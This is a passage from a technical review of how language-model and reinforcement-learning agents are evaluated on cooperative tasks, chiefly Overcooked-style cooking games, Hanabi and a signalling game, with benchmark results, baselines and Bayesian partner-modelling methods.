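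Scores from different harnesses are even harder to compare. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* turns a language model's reasoning into a fixed decision tree. It uses ProAgent and *CausalPlan* as baselines but leaves out an agent that takes spoken-style commands in a modified kitchen, on the grounds that a direct comparison would not separate the quality of that agent's decisions from the effects of its extra communication channel and different game rules.

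### Choosing every single move

Without macro-actions, the model has to navigate the kitchen itself. *VS-BENCH* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 15 vision-language models from 2025 or earlier, which take images as well as text. Each model played both cooks in ten episodes of 50 steps, choosing among the game's six basic actions.

Because few pairs would finish a soup in 50 steps, Xu and colleagues also gave points for progress: 2 for each onion in the pot, 2 for fetching a dish at the right time and 2 for filling it. Delivery earned 10 more, so a complete soup was worth 20 points. The best possible pair delivered two soups, for 40 points. Xu and colleagues then rescaled the scores so that random play counts as 0 and the best possible play as 100.

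Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 17.1, followed by OpenAI's o3 at 15.6. Five of the 15 models did no better than random play. The top score corresponds to only 7 of the 40 raw points, about what a pair would earn by putting three onions in the pot and sometimes fetching a dish.

Small mistakes add up quickly when a model chooses every move. If a trip takes 20 moves and the model gets each one right 95 per cent of the time, it completes the trip without a mistake only 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36 per cent of the time. A model with a route-finder just has to choose the destination.

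The models also misread the images. When Xu and colleagues asked them to name what was on each of the kitchen's 20 tiles, o3 got 70 per cent right and Gemini 2.5 Pro 55 per cent. But these errors probably don't explain all of the models' difficulties, because the reasoning models improved only slightly when the researchers replaced the images with text descriptions in three of the benchmark's ten games.

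The benchmark separately tests whether the models can predict another cook's next move. The models saw four consecutive frames from recorded human games and had to choose among the six actions, so random guessing would be right 16.7 per cent of the time. o3 did best, with 40.5 per cent, followed by GPT-4.1 with 27 per cent. But GPT-4.1 was among the models that cooked no better than random, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the best cooking score, predicted only 22 per cent of moves.

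Xu and colleagues treat this prediction task as a measure of theory of mind. It is a rough measure at best, because someone who has taken three steps to the left will often take a fourth, and a model can predict that without knowing what the person wants. The results do show that a model can be relatively good at predicting what a cook will do and still be unable to cook.

### Letting a search choose the move

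DTPAgent also seems to work with single moves, but the language model doesn't choose them. *Towards Foresighted AI Cooperators with LLM-driven Decision-Time Planning* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses two copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to simulate what would happen after each possible move. One predicts the partner's next action, and the other predicts the next state of the kitchen and any points earned. Both prompts include examples from the game so far, so the predictions can improve as examples of the partner's play accumulate, without further training.

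To evaluate a move, the agent simulates a future that starts with it. The first model supplies the partner's response and the second supplies the result. From then on, the agent's own simulated moves are random, and the simulation continues to the end of the episode. The agent repeats this M times, normally ten, and scores the move by the best of the simulated futures:

Q(s, a) = max { R₁(s, a), …, R_M(s, a) }

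Here s is the current state of the kitchen, a is the move, and R is the total reward in one simulated future, with later rewards counting for less. The agent then makes the move with the highest Q.

Taking the best future makes sense for the agent's own random moves, because it can choose the lucky ones later, but less sense for the partner's. Suppose one move earns 20 points in one future out of ten, when the partner does something unlikely, and nothing in the other nine. Another move earns 18 points every time. The formula ranks the first move higher, even though it earns 2 points on average. This is the same kind of optimism that Carroll and colleagues warned about in agents that learn by self-play.

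With human proxies as partners, DTPAgent averaged about 170 points in Cramped Room and between 117 and 120 in Counter Circuit. It generally beat ProAgent running on the same small model, so a weak model can score far higher with DTPAgent's search than with ProAgent's prompting.

It is harder to tell whether the score comes from the model or the search. The search needs decent predictions, since scores dropped significantly when Jing and colleagues replaced either model with random guesses. The language model correctly predicted 50 to 62 per cent of the partner's moves, depending on the layout, compared with about 17 per cent for random guesses and 14 to 24 per cent for copying the partner's action from the most similar earlier situation.

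The choice of language model for the predictions, however, made little difference. Jing and colleagues tried five small models from different developers, and the agent's scores as the first cook in Counter Circuit ranged only from 114 to 122. Simulating more futures generally raised the score. Both results suggest that much of the agent's skill comes from the search.

The missing experiment is to use the real simulator to predict the kitchen. The game's own code computes exactly what happens when a cook drops an onion into a pot, so a language model can at best match it. If the score rose, the increase would show how many points the model's mistakes about the kitchen had lost. Any remaining benefit from the language model would have to come from its predictions of the partner.

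Even that would need a better comparison than random guesses. The agent moves at random in the simulated futures, so the simulated partner probably makes most of the soups. If the partner moves at random too, hardly any soups get made, and the search has little basis for choosing between actions. A more useful control would simulate every partner as the same ordinary, competent cook. If DTPAgent did no better than this control, it would need only a general idea of how people cook, and no information about the particular partner.

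### Stopping the clock

The simulation is slow. If followed exactly, the procedure compares six moves, simulates ten futures for each and makes two predictions per simulated step. At the start of a 400-step game, that is 6 × 10 × 400 × 2 = 48,000 predictions before the first move. Simulations only ten steps long would still need 1,200. Jing and colleagues acknowledge that the method requires a lot of computation, but this doesn't lower the agent's score, because an episode lasts a fixed number of game steps however long the agent takes over each.

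A human partner wouldn't wait for the model to decide. If the game ran at five steps a second and the model took four seconds, 20 steps would go by, which is how long a soup takes to cook. By then the partner might have done the job the model was planning to do.

*LLM-Powered Hierarchical Language Agent for Real-time Human-AI Coordination* (2023) describes an early attempt to deal with this by splitting the agent into a Slow Mind, which works out what the person wants and handles the conversation, and a Fast Mind, which chooses macro-actions. For comparison, the paper tests a version with only the Slow Mind, which also has to choose the macro-actions and try again whenever it picks an illegal one. Each retry adds a delay, so the harness's error checking can slow the agent down during a real-time game.

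### One model for both cooks

Cooking is still difficult for newer models, even when the game clock stops for them. *DUOCOOK* (Jiao, Regmi and colleagues, 2026) uses 20 kitchens with three-dimensional graphics, based on levels from the commercial game. Some have shared equipment, some have floors or counters that move, and some separate the cooks so that they must pass things across a counter. One vision-language model controls both cooks but decides separately for each.

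For every decision, the model gets an overhead picture of the kitchen with a labelled grid, and about 3,600 words of instructions. The text includes the recipes, the waiting orders and what the other cook is doing, but not the locations of the pots and ingredients, which the model has to find in the picture. The model then chooses an operation and a target tile, and the game engine moves the cook there. The engine also accepts a target one tile away from the right one. Unlike some harnesses, this one leaves impossible options in the list.

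Four orders arrive during each 4,000-step episode. A delivery earns 20 points plus a tip for speed. Jiao and colleagues ran each model once per kitchen, at a low reasoning setting, and compared them with a script that follows a fixed list of priorities. The script had privileged access to the true locations of all the equipment and to which operations were possible.

The table below gives the main results. The notebook is a list of observations that both cooks can read and write. The last two columns show how the score changes after adding the notebook to the full prompt, and after cutting the prompt to about 440 words without the notebook.

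| Controller | Score with notebook | Orders completed | Effect of notebook | Effect of short prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 35.1 | 35.0% | −5.7 | −14.6 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 28.6 | 28.8% | +5.2 | 2 or less either way |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 12.8 | 12.5% | +1.9 | 2 or less either way |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.2 | 8.8% | +4.8 | 2 or less either way |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 7.8 | 7.5% | −5.8 | −10.3 |
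| Script (no notebook or prompt) | 20.2 | 21.3% | – | – |

No model completed all four orders in any episode, and nearly half of the episodes in the main test ended without a correct delivery. Still, two models beat the script despite having to find everything in the picture. This is a sign of planning ability, because the engine can walk a cook to a pot but the model has to choose what goes in it.

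The script is not a very strong baseline, however. It ranks passing items across the counter last, and in the kitchens that separate the cooks it completed only 8 per cent of orders, compared with 58 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. Reordering the script's priorities would probably close part of that gap.

The notebook had no consistent effect. It helped three models and hurt two, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Two models also chose wrong targets more often with the notebook, which may mean that keeping notes interfered with the cooking.

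Shortening the prompt removed the descriptions of the equipment, the strategy advice and the information about the other cook all at once. With the short prompt, GPT-6 Astra completed 21 of 80 orders, down from 31. Astra may have done worse because it had relied on the programmer's knowledge, but with one run per kitchen the drop could also be chance (p = 0.21). Even with the short prompt, Astra and Muse Spark completed more orders than the script.

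DuoCook can't measure whether a model understands another mind, and Jiao and colleagues don't claim that it does. The same model plays both cooks, so it can usually predict what the other cook will do by considering what it would do itself. With the full prompt, it barely needs to predict anything, because the prompt gives the other cook's current operation and target.

The cooks also have few chances to hold different beliefs about the kitchen, because each sees the whole room whenever it makes a decision. A note in the notebook can be out of date, but both cooks read the same notes, so they would tend to make the same mistake. The game therefore offers little opportunity for a false-belief test. Instead, DuoCook measures whether a model can read a kitchen from a picture, plan two people's work and choose operations that the engine can carry out.

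### Keeping the code and replacing the model

To find out how much of a score comes from the harness, researchers can replace the language model with a program that has no understanding of the partner, while keeping the kitchen description, the list of macro-actions, the checks and the route-finder. One replacement should choose at random among the legal macro-actions. Another should follow a short list of rules, such as "if you are holding soup, serve it; if a pot is full, fetch a dish; otherwise fetch an onion".

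Suppose that, with the same partners, the random chooser scores 60 points, the rules score 180 and the language model scores 190. The model beats the random chooser by 130 points but the rules by only 10, or half a soup. If the rules scored 100 instead, the model would beat them by 90 points, or four and a half soups, and the reason for the gain would be worth investigating.

An agent that chooses at random can do surprisingly well if the surrounding code helps it enough. If it picks among legal macro-actions, it will eventually produce a soup, because an onion stays in the pot once it is there. Random single moves produce almost nothing, as the VS-Bench results show. Baselines must therefore run in the same harness as the model. They should also face the same partners and get the same information, unlike DuoCook's script.

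Several of the studies above come close to this control. Xu and colleagues compared their models with random play, but in a game of single moves, where the harness gives little help. Jing and colleagues replaced the language models that make predictions but kept the search that makes the choices. Jiao and colleagues ran their script on the same engine as the models, but the script had extra information. None of these studies ran the full control, and a brief literature search found no others that had, though it may well have missed some.

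ProAgent would be a good place to start, since many later agents build on it or are compared with it. The experiment would also be cheap. Jiao and colleagues paid about $5.41 in model fees for an episode of DuoCook with GPT-6 Astra, and a random or rule-based chooser costs nothing to query.

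## Tests with partners the agent has not met

Even with a good baseline, a test is not very informative if the partners are all alike. Researchers therefore collect a pool of varied partners, keep them out of the agent's training and report the agent's average score, which depends heavily on the partners chosen.

### What different partners bring

The easiest partners to make are self-play agents trained from different random seeds. They usually cook well, so they mainly test whether an agent can cope with unfamiliar conventions. Population-based training may not produce more variety, since Knott and colleagues warn that in cooperative games the members of a population tend to settle on overly specific habits.

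Two other methods directly aim to vary the training partners. Fictitious co-play includes half-trained agents, so the partners differ in skill. An agent that has only played with experts may wait a long time for a beginner to bring a plate. Maximum-entropy training rewards the population for varied behaviour, so its members should choose different routes and jobs.

Human proxies have some of the habits and hesitations of real players, at least in situations that resemble the recorded games. Elsewhere they can behave in ways no person would. A programmer can set each trait of a hand-written cook separately. The one that Knott and colleagues built has settings for how many tasks it plans ahead, how often it pauses and how readily it backs off after a collision. A researcher can make it as slow or stubborn as the test requires, but it varies only in ways that somebody thought of.

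A partner that is another language model may interpret the same words differently or follow a different convention about who goes first. Two models that share a harness are less independent than they seem, because they receive the same advice and choose from the same macro-actions. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* that agents from separate developers are unlikely to share a harness.

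A pool can also contain fewer distinct partners than its size suggests. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, who are not the team behind ProAgent, measured the variety in pools of eight cooks. They put all eight in the same kitchen states and compared how likely each was to choose each of the six actions:

D = H(average of the cooks' action probabilities) − average of H(each cook's action probabilities)

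H is entropy, a measure of how uncertain a choice is. It is 0 bits for a choice that never varies and 1 bit for a fair coin toss. Suppose one cook always goes left and another always goes up. Each cook's entropy is 0, but the average of their behavior is a fair coin toss, so D = 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If both cooks instead toss a fair coin between left and up, each is unpredictable but they choose with the same probabilities, so D = 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

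Across the five standard layouts, the maximum-entropy pool scored 0.336 and the fictitious co-play pool 0.309. A pool made by CoMeDi, another method designed to produce different conventions, scored 0.429. In Forced Coordination, two of the eight maximum-entropy cooks differed by only 0.005, so that pool effectively had about seven members. The measure also counts all differences in action equally, including those that don't affect a partner.

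A good average can hide a complete failure even when the partners differ. Suppose one agent scores 180 with each of ten partners, and another scores 200 with nine of them and 0 with the tenth, so both average 180. If the tenth partner represents a common kind of person, the second agent is useless to all of those people. Adding more easy partners makes the failure harder to see, since with 99 easy partners and the same difficult one, the second agent averages 198. The score with the worst partner and the number of games that fell below some minimum are therefore worth reporting.

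### Unit tests for cooks

Researchers can deliberately create a difficult partner or situation instead of waiting for one to turn up. Knott and colleagues took this idea from software engineering, where a unit test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and checks the result. They had first tested agents with human partners, but human play varied so much that they would have needed very large samples.

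Their suite has ten kinds of test, each with several starting positions, in four new layouts. A test specifies the state of the kitchen, what the partner does, and what the agent must do within a time limit. The tests fall into these categories:

- *State robustness*: the right response is roughly the same whoever the partner is. For example, a finished soup is sitting on a counter, and the agent has to pick it up and deliver it.
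- *Agent robustness*: the right response depends on the partner, but the agent can work it out from the current scene. In one test, the partner is blocking the dispenser that the agent needs, so the agent has to take the object from a counter instead.
- *Agent robustness with memory*: the agent has to have watched the partner for a while. In one test, the partner has stopped moving, as if the player had left the keyboard, and the agent has to take over its jobs.

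Knott and colleagues kept only situations in which the right response was obvious. For example, if the partner is carrying a dish and the pot needs an onion, the agent should fetch the onion. If the partner's hands are empty, fetching either a dish or an onion could be right, depending on the partner's preference, so Knott and colleagues left that situation out. This makes the tests easy to score, but it excludes many of the situations in which knowing the particular partner would help most.

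They used the suite to evaluate three ways of improving an agent that had trained with a single imitator of human play. The first replaced the imitator with the hand-written cook, which behaves sensibly in a wider range of states. The second trained the agent with a population of partners. The third, called diverse starts, began training games from states that had occurred when people played together. For comparison, they also measured each agent's average reward with a validation pool of ten imitators and ten hand-written cooks that it hadn't trained with.

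Training agents from diverse starting states improved nearly all the test results. But average reward stayed about the same for agents trained with imitators and fell for those trained with hand-written cooks. Someone who looked only at average reward would have rejected a method that helped agents handle unusual situations.

Training with 20 imitators instead of one improved both measures. Training with 20 hand-written cooks mostly had no effect or made results worse, perhaps because partners that varied so much were too hard to learn from. A single hand-written partner helped with unusual states, but that advantage disappeared once the agents also trained with diverse starts.

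Agents trained with ten imitators and ten hand-written cooks did about as well on the unit tests as those trained with 20 imitators, but earned a much higher average reward. Knott and colleagues think this is most likely because the validation pool was also a mixture of imitators and hand-written cooks. The whole gain in reward came from one layout, Bottleneck, a kitchen with a corridor that only one cook can pass through at a time.

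The two measures gave the most conflicting results for the practice partners themselves. With the validation pool, the best imitators averaged 71.8 points and the hand-written cooks, whose settings were fitted to human play, averaged 77.7, a difference of less than a third of the points for one soup. On the state tests, the imitators passed 21 per cent and the hand-written cooks passed 81 per cent.

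### GPT-4 with unfamiliar partners

*LLM-Coordination* (Agashe, Fan and colleagues, 2023; published in *Findings* of NAACL 2025) tested whether language models could do without this kind of training. Its benchmark combines complete games with a separate set of questions about what is happening in them. The models date from the GPT-4 era, so the results don't describe current ones, but few studies since then have given the same models both kinds of test.

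The harness gives the model each cook's walking distance to every dispenser and pot, whether the partner is in the way, and the macro-actions that are currently possible. The prompt also states that the two cooks have agreed on certain conventions. That is reasonable when two copies of a model play together, but Agashe and colleagues used the same prompt with unfamiliar partners, who had not agreed to any conventions.

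These are the average scores when each agent played with another of the same type. The first two columns show scores for small networks trained by reinforcement learning, one in self-play and one in a population.

| Layout | Self-play network | Population network | GPT-4-turbo | GPT-4o | Mixtral 8x7B | GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 199 | 217 | 173 | 160 | 47 | 33 |
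| Coordination Ring | 191 | 174 | 140 | 67 | 113 | 40 |
| Forced Coordination | 152 | 170 | 180 | 120 | 47 | 67 |
| Counter Circuit | 122 | 140 | 160 | 160 | 100 | 53 |

GPT-4-turbo also beat both networks in Asymmetric Advantages, with 260 points. It trailed the better network by 44 points in Cramped Room and 51 in Coordination Ring, so Agashe and colleagues overstate its results when they conclude that it matched or outperformed the trained agents across all layouts. The other language models had the same harness but did much worse in most kitchens, so the choice of model clearly mattered here.

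Next, they paired GPT-4-turbo with human proxies and compared it with a network trained with a human imitator and with hidden-utility self-play, a method designed for unfamiliar partners. The scores below are averages over both starting positions, and the last column repeats GPT-4-turbo's score when paired with a copy of itself.

| Layout | Network trained with imitator | Hidden-utility self-play | GPT-4-turbo | GPT-4-turbo with its copy |
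|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 160 | – | 160 | 173 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 126 | 259 | 190 | 260 |
| Coordination Ring | 128 | 160 | 150 | 140 |
| Forced Coordination | 68 | – | 100 | 180 |
| Counter Circuit | 64 | 107 | 120 | 160 |

GPT-4-turbo did well for an agent that had never practised. But it played only one game from each position, so a single extra soup would raise its average by 10 points. Its score also fell by 70 points or more in two kitchens when it played with a proxy instead of a copy of itself. The proxy may account for at least some of the drop in Forced Coordination, where Carroll and colleagues found that their proxies cooked poorly. Averaging also obscures a large difference between positions for the imitator-trained network, which scored 179 from one position in Asymmetric Advantages and 73 from the other.

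The card game Hanabi is a harder test because each player sees the other's cards but not their own, and the two can exchange only a few hints. Out of a maximum of 25 points, GPT-4-turbo averaged 13.7 with a copy of itself, and 15.0 and 12.0 with two versions of a strong agent trained to avoid arbitrary conventions. A self-play network averaged 23.7 with a copy of itself but only 11.3 and 8.0 with the same two agents. Each average covers just three games. GPT-4-turbo lost little when its partner changed, but its scores were mediocre with all three partners.

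The questions come from 66 difficult moments in the cooking game, Hanabi and two chase games. Each moment has three multiple-choice questions, making 198 in all. One is about the environment, such as how many onions a pot still needs. Another is about the partner, such as what it intends to do next. The third is about joint planning, and the answer is the best next action.

GPT-4-turbo got more than 80 per cent of the environment questions right. Most models did worse on the questions about the partner, although GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o did well. On joint planning, the best model scored below 40 per cent, and some open models did worse than random guessing.

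The models were generally weak at reading their partners, but the one that Agashe and colleagues tested with unfamiliar partners was among the better ones. It played robustly in the games but usually got the planning questions wrong, even though both required it to choose the next action.

The difficulty of the questions may explain much of this. Agashe and colleagues deliberately chose moments that require thought about the partner, and most steps in a real game don't. Each question also has only one right answer, while in the game the second-best action may waste only a few steps. For example, fetching an onion when a dish was slightly more urgent still helps make a soup.

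Agashe and colleagues also note that a cook can usually choose well by looking at the kitchen. Across the four models that played the games, cooking scores correlated closely with how well the models answered questions about the environment, but only moderately with how well they answered questions about the partner. Four models are too few to be very confident in that difference, but we would expect it if the models relied mostly on scripted competence.

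### Two sensible codes that clash

Hayler and colleagues wrote nine small games instead of using a cooking game, because failures in a complicated game can have too many causes. Each game was built around a particular coordination problem. The researchers told the models that they would be scored on how well they played with independent partners.

The main example, Cat & Dog, resembles the earlier guessing game with light bulbs, but the light has no fixed meaning. Alice sees either a cat or a dog. She can quit for 1 point, give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal too, or use a light that Bob can see. Leaving the light off or turning it on doesn't change the score. Bob can then quit for half a point or guess the animal. A right guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10, and the players share the total.

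If Alice removes the wall, Bob can't go wrong and they earn −5 + 10 = 5 points. A code would earn the full 10, but only if both use the same one:

| | Bob reads "on" as cat | Bob reads "on" as dog |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice uses "on" for cat** | 10 | −10 |
| **Alice uses "on" for dog** | −10 | 10 |

Let q be the probability that Bob reads the light as Alice intends. If he always guesses, her signal is worth 10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10 points on average. This is more than the 5 points from removing the wall only if q is above 0.75. With a stranger, q is about 0.5 and the signal is worth about 0 points, so Alice should remove the wall.

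Either code can seem obvious, so two agents may choose different ones. Some agents match the first animal with the first setting, so "on" means cat. Others treat off and on as 0 and 1, so cat, the first animal, goes with "off". In one game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and wrote that there was no real reason to prefer either code, but still used "on" for cat to try for the 10 points. GPT-5.2, as Bob, interpreted the light as a warning and guessed dog. Alphabetical order also depends on the language, since the German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

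In one experiment, Hayler and colleagues paired four models in every combination, with five games for each. These are the average scores:

| Alice | Bob: Grok 4.5 | Bob: Gemini 3.1 Pro | Bob: DeepSeek V3.2 | Bob: GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Grok 4.5** | 0 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **DeepSeek V3.2** | −1 | 3 | 7 | −1 |
| **GPT-5.2** | 5 | 2 | −1 | 6 |

The 12 pairs of different models average only 2.9 points, although Alice could have guaranteed 5 with any Bob who names the animal he sees. Each pair played five games, which is too few to say much about any one pair.

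Hayler and colleagues also had five models write programs that played both roles. On average, a program scored 9.75 with itself, 2.41 with another program by the same model, and −0.51 with programs by other models. Gemini 3 Pro's programs always used the same code, so they earned 10 points with each other, but they averaged −1.63 with other models' programs. In the game of Yokai, Wolski and colleagues found that different seeds could substitute for different implementations of one method. In Hayler and colleagues' test, several programs from one language model would be a very poor substitute for programs from another.

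Stronger models didn't reliably do better. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about three quarters of its games as Alice, while the newer GPT-5.6 Sol rarely did. The small Qwen3-14B nearly always removed it. The far larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned on the light whichever animal it saw, so the light gave Bob no information about the animal.

More reasoning had mixed effects too. The table shows how often three recent models removed the wall at different reasoning settings:

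| Model | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

Extra reasoning evidently helped Claude Opus 5 a great deal, but GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.23 at the low reasoning setting to 0.86 at the high one. Hayler and colleagues found that the smaller models were more likely to invent a convention and assume the partner shared it when they reasoned more.

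Hayler and colleagues consider weak theory of mind one of the causes of the models' failures in Cat & Dog, but they caution that the game can't separate it from a failure to recognise that no convention exists. The models were also strongly averse to the 5-point penalty for removing the wall, so an Alice who knew that Bob might misread the light could still have risked using it. Success isn't clear evidence of theory of mind either, because an agent can follow the fixed rule "always remove the wall" without thinking about Bob.

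Hayler and colleagues produced that behaviour with only a shared instruction. They told the models to avoid any signal that could be replaced by an equivalent one, and all 16 pairings in the table then scored exactly 5.

Results with the same instruction show why failures need to be counted separately from the average score. In another of the games, the players can take a safe 8 points or try a code that earns 10 if it works and can earn nothing if it doesn't. Two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 7.80 points without the instruction and 7.78 with it, but the share of games that earned no points fell from 21 to 3 per cent.

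### New partners in new kitchens

Trained networks have become much better at playing with unfamiliar partners. Most earlier methods trained and tested an agent in the same kitchen, so only the partner was new. Zhang and colleagues changed both the partner and the kitchen in their method, cross-environment co-play.

One method first trains several self-play agents across a large set of automatically generated kitchens and saves copies of them at different stages of training. A new agent then trains with these copies as partners, also in many kitchens. As a side task, it predicts the next state of the kitchen, which requires some idea of what the partner is about to do. Agents trained without this task did worse in cross-play.

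In a simple foraging game, both players must stand on the same goal. With new partners and new goal positions, the agent did about twice as well as one that had trained in varied environments but only with itself. Varied environments alone had not kept the self-play agents from forming habits that new partners did not share.

The agent also had the best average cross-play score in the five standard kitchens, though it had never trained in them and most of its rivals had trained separately in each one. In 100 newly generated kitchens, those rivals failed, and the agent still outscored the one trained only in self-play. The cross-play partners were other agents trained by the same method, so they were only somewhat unfamiliar. But the agent also did best with human proxies, and with real people in the two ring layouts.

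Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the agent adapted to its partner's skill level. They collected kitchen states that the agent had often reached with beginners, intermediate partners and experts, and compared its actions in the same state across the three levels. In all five layouts, its actions varied with the partner's level more than chance would explain (p < 0.001).

In one of these states, in Coordination Ring, the agent is holding an onion, the upper pot contains two onions and needs one more, and the right-hand pot contains one. With an expert partner, the agent tends to use the right-hand pot, which is closer and which the expert can help fill. With a beginner, it tends to go to the upper pot and complete that soup itself.

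This is good evidence that the agent treats partners differently. However, games with a beginner move more slowly, so the agent may reach the same state later or by a different route, and its memory might reflect that difference instead of the partner's skill. The comparison also doesn't measure how many points the agent earns by behaving differently. Zhang and colleagues say the agent's memory captures a partner's broad skill level rather than its specific intentions.

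### Robust with everyone, adapted to no one

An agent can be robust without adapting to its partner. In the Cat & Dog table, Gemini 3.1 Pro as Alice had the most consistent results, scoring exactly 5 points in all 20 games with four different Bobs. The only way to score 5 is to remove the wall and let Bob name the animal, so Gemini did the same thing with every partner.

Since the game lasts one round, Alice couldn't have used anything she learned about Bob. Hayler and colleagues also wrote a ten-round version, in which coloured levers replace the animals and two shapes replace the light. A pair that gives up points to reveal the answer every round earns 50 points. A pair that tries a code and keeps it can earn 100. If the first guess is wrong but both players learn from it, they can still earn −10 + 9 × 10 = 80.

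Playing with copies of themselves, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 points in this game and GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7. When told to avoid arbitrary signals, both scored exactly 50. Their failure rates fell from 4 and 16 per cent to zero, but they also stopped forming conventions with their partners, which lowered their scores by between 33 and 46 points a game.

An agent that always does whichever cooking task is needed next is robust in the same way. If its partner stops moving, the agent takes over the partner's work because that work still needs doing, without detecting that the partner has stopped. This may be how the hand-written planner without memory passed three quarters of the tests that were meant to require memory.

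A researcher could test whether an agent adapts to its partner by interrupting a game and replacing the agent's memory with one from a game with a different partner, while leaving the kitchen unchanged. If the agent had adapted in a useful way, its score should fall, whereas an agent that treats all partners alike would play as before.

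## Agents with a built-in model of the partner

Replacing an agent's memory can change how it plays only if the agent remembers something about its partner. Several research teams have built agents with a separate component that estimates what the partner is doing and passes the estimate to the part that chooses the next job. Researchers can switch this component off to measure how many points it added.

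### Inferring a goal from movement

Many of these components reason backwards, from what the partner does to what it is trying to do. They use Bayes' rule, as in the earlier example of the partner approaching the pot:

P(goal | action, state) ∝ P(action | goal, state) × P(goal)

Here P(goal) is the agent's belief before the partner moves. P(action | goal, state) is the likelihood, the probability of the move if the partner had that goal. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the agent finishes by scaling the results to add up to 1.

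Suppose the partner is between an onion dispenser to the west and a dish dispenser to the east, and the agent considers the two goals equally likely. A cook who wants dishes would step east with probability 0.8, and one who wants onions would do so with probability 0.2. After one step east, the agent's belief that the partner wants dishes is (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.80. After a second step east, it is (0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 0.94. If the partner then steps west, the belief falls back to 0.80.

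If both dispensers were to the east, a step east would be equally likely under either goal, and the belief would stay at 0.5. The agent also considers only the goals on its list, so a partner who walks east just to get out of the way would look like one fetching dishes.

The likelihoods have to come from somewhere. In *inverse planning*, the agent works out how it would pursue each goal itself, and assumes that the partner is more likely to make moves that serve its goal well. The usual formula is

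P(action | goal, state) ∝ exp(β × Q(state, action))

where Q measures how good the move is for that goal and β is how reliably the agent expects its partner to choose good moves. In our example, if there are only two possible moves and the right one is worth 1 more than the wrong one, β = 1.39 gives the probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. With β = 0, the agent expects random moves and never learns anything. With a very large β, one clumsy step practically rules out the partner's real goal.

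### Who is doing which job

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) brought inverse planning to the cooking game in *Too many cooks*, with an algorithm called Bayesian Delegation. Their cooks try to chop and assemble the ingredients for a dish in as few steps as possible. Each cook keeps a belief about how the jobs are divided among all the cooks. With two cooks and two jobs there are four possibilities, because the cooks can take separate jobs in two ways or work together on either one.

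The starting belief favours jobs that the cooks can finish quickly and rules out jobs that can't begin yet. The agent updates this belief after every move, chooses the most probable division of jobs and does its own share. If the cooks have different jobs, the agent predicts its partner's route as if the partner expected everyone else to stand still, and plans around it. If they share a job, the agent imagines one planner controlling both cooks and carries out its half of that plan. Two cooks can therefore pass food across a counter without having agreed to.

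Wang and colleagues compared the full algorithm with versions that lacked one part. The table shows the average number of steps, with a limit of 100, when all the cooks in a kitchen were of the same type.

| Agent | Starting belief | Updates on others' moves | Two cooks | Three cooks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | Favours quick jobs | Yes | 35.3 | 34.5 |
| Fixed Beliefs | Favours quick jobs | No | 37.6 | 41.3 |
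| Uniform Priors | Even odds | Yes | 50.4 | 56.8 |
| Greedy | None: takes its own quickest job | No | 71.1 | 75.9 |

With two cooks, watching the partner saved only about two steps, which could easily be chance given the published error margins. The starting belief, which the agent calculates from the kitchen alone, saved 15 steps. Two copies of the agent that both expect the quick jobs to come first will mostly agree on who does what without watching each other. With three cooks, watching saved about seven steps.

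A shared starting belief works best when the partner is a copy of the same agent. Wang and colleagues report that Bayesian Delegation also did better than the alternatives with other types of agent, and that its guesses about who was doing what resembled those of people who watched the cooks.

### When to abandon a plan

ProAgent doesn't drop a macro-action just because its partner switches tasks while the harness is carrying it out. As a result, ProAgent may arrive with a clean plate just after its partner has fetched one.

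*Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* describes BayesBeliefAgent, an agent from August 2026 that can interrupt itself. Ordinary code, rather than the language model, tracks which macro-action the partner is carrying out. The code has no access to the partner's program, so it calculates what the agent's own route-finder would do for each macro-action and compares that with the partner's moves.

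The agent bases its starting belief on what the partner has already done in the game. The code counts the macro-actions that the partner seems to have completed, adds 1 to each count so that no macro-action starts with a probability of zero, and divides by the new total. If there were six possible macro-actions and the partner had washed plates three times and fetched rice once, washing would start at (3 + 1) / (4 + 6) = 0.4, fetching rice at 0.2 and each of the others at 0.1.

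The code detects a change of job by multiplying the likelihoods of the partner's recent moves, up to ten, under its current best guess of the partner's job. A product below 0.04 counts as a contradiction. With the likelihoods in our example, two steps in the wrong direction give 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which is on the threshold, and a third gives 0.008. But expected steps also lower the product. Nine expected steps and one odd one give 0.8⁹ × 0.2 ≈ 0.027, so the agent could react to a single stray step after a long walk.

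The agent interrupts itself only if further conditions hold. Its guess about the partner's job must have stayed the same for three updates and have a probability of at least 0.65. The agent must also be in the middle of a macro-action and must not have interrupted itself in the last six steps. The code checks for a contradiction before it updates the belief, because the updated belief may already have moved to a job that explains the partner's unexpected step. If all the conditions hold, the language model sees the new belief and chooses a macro-action again.

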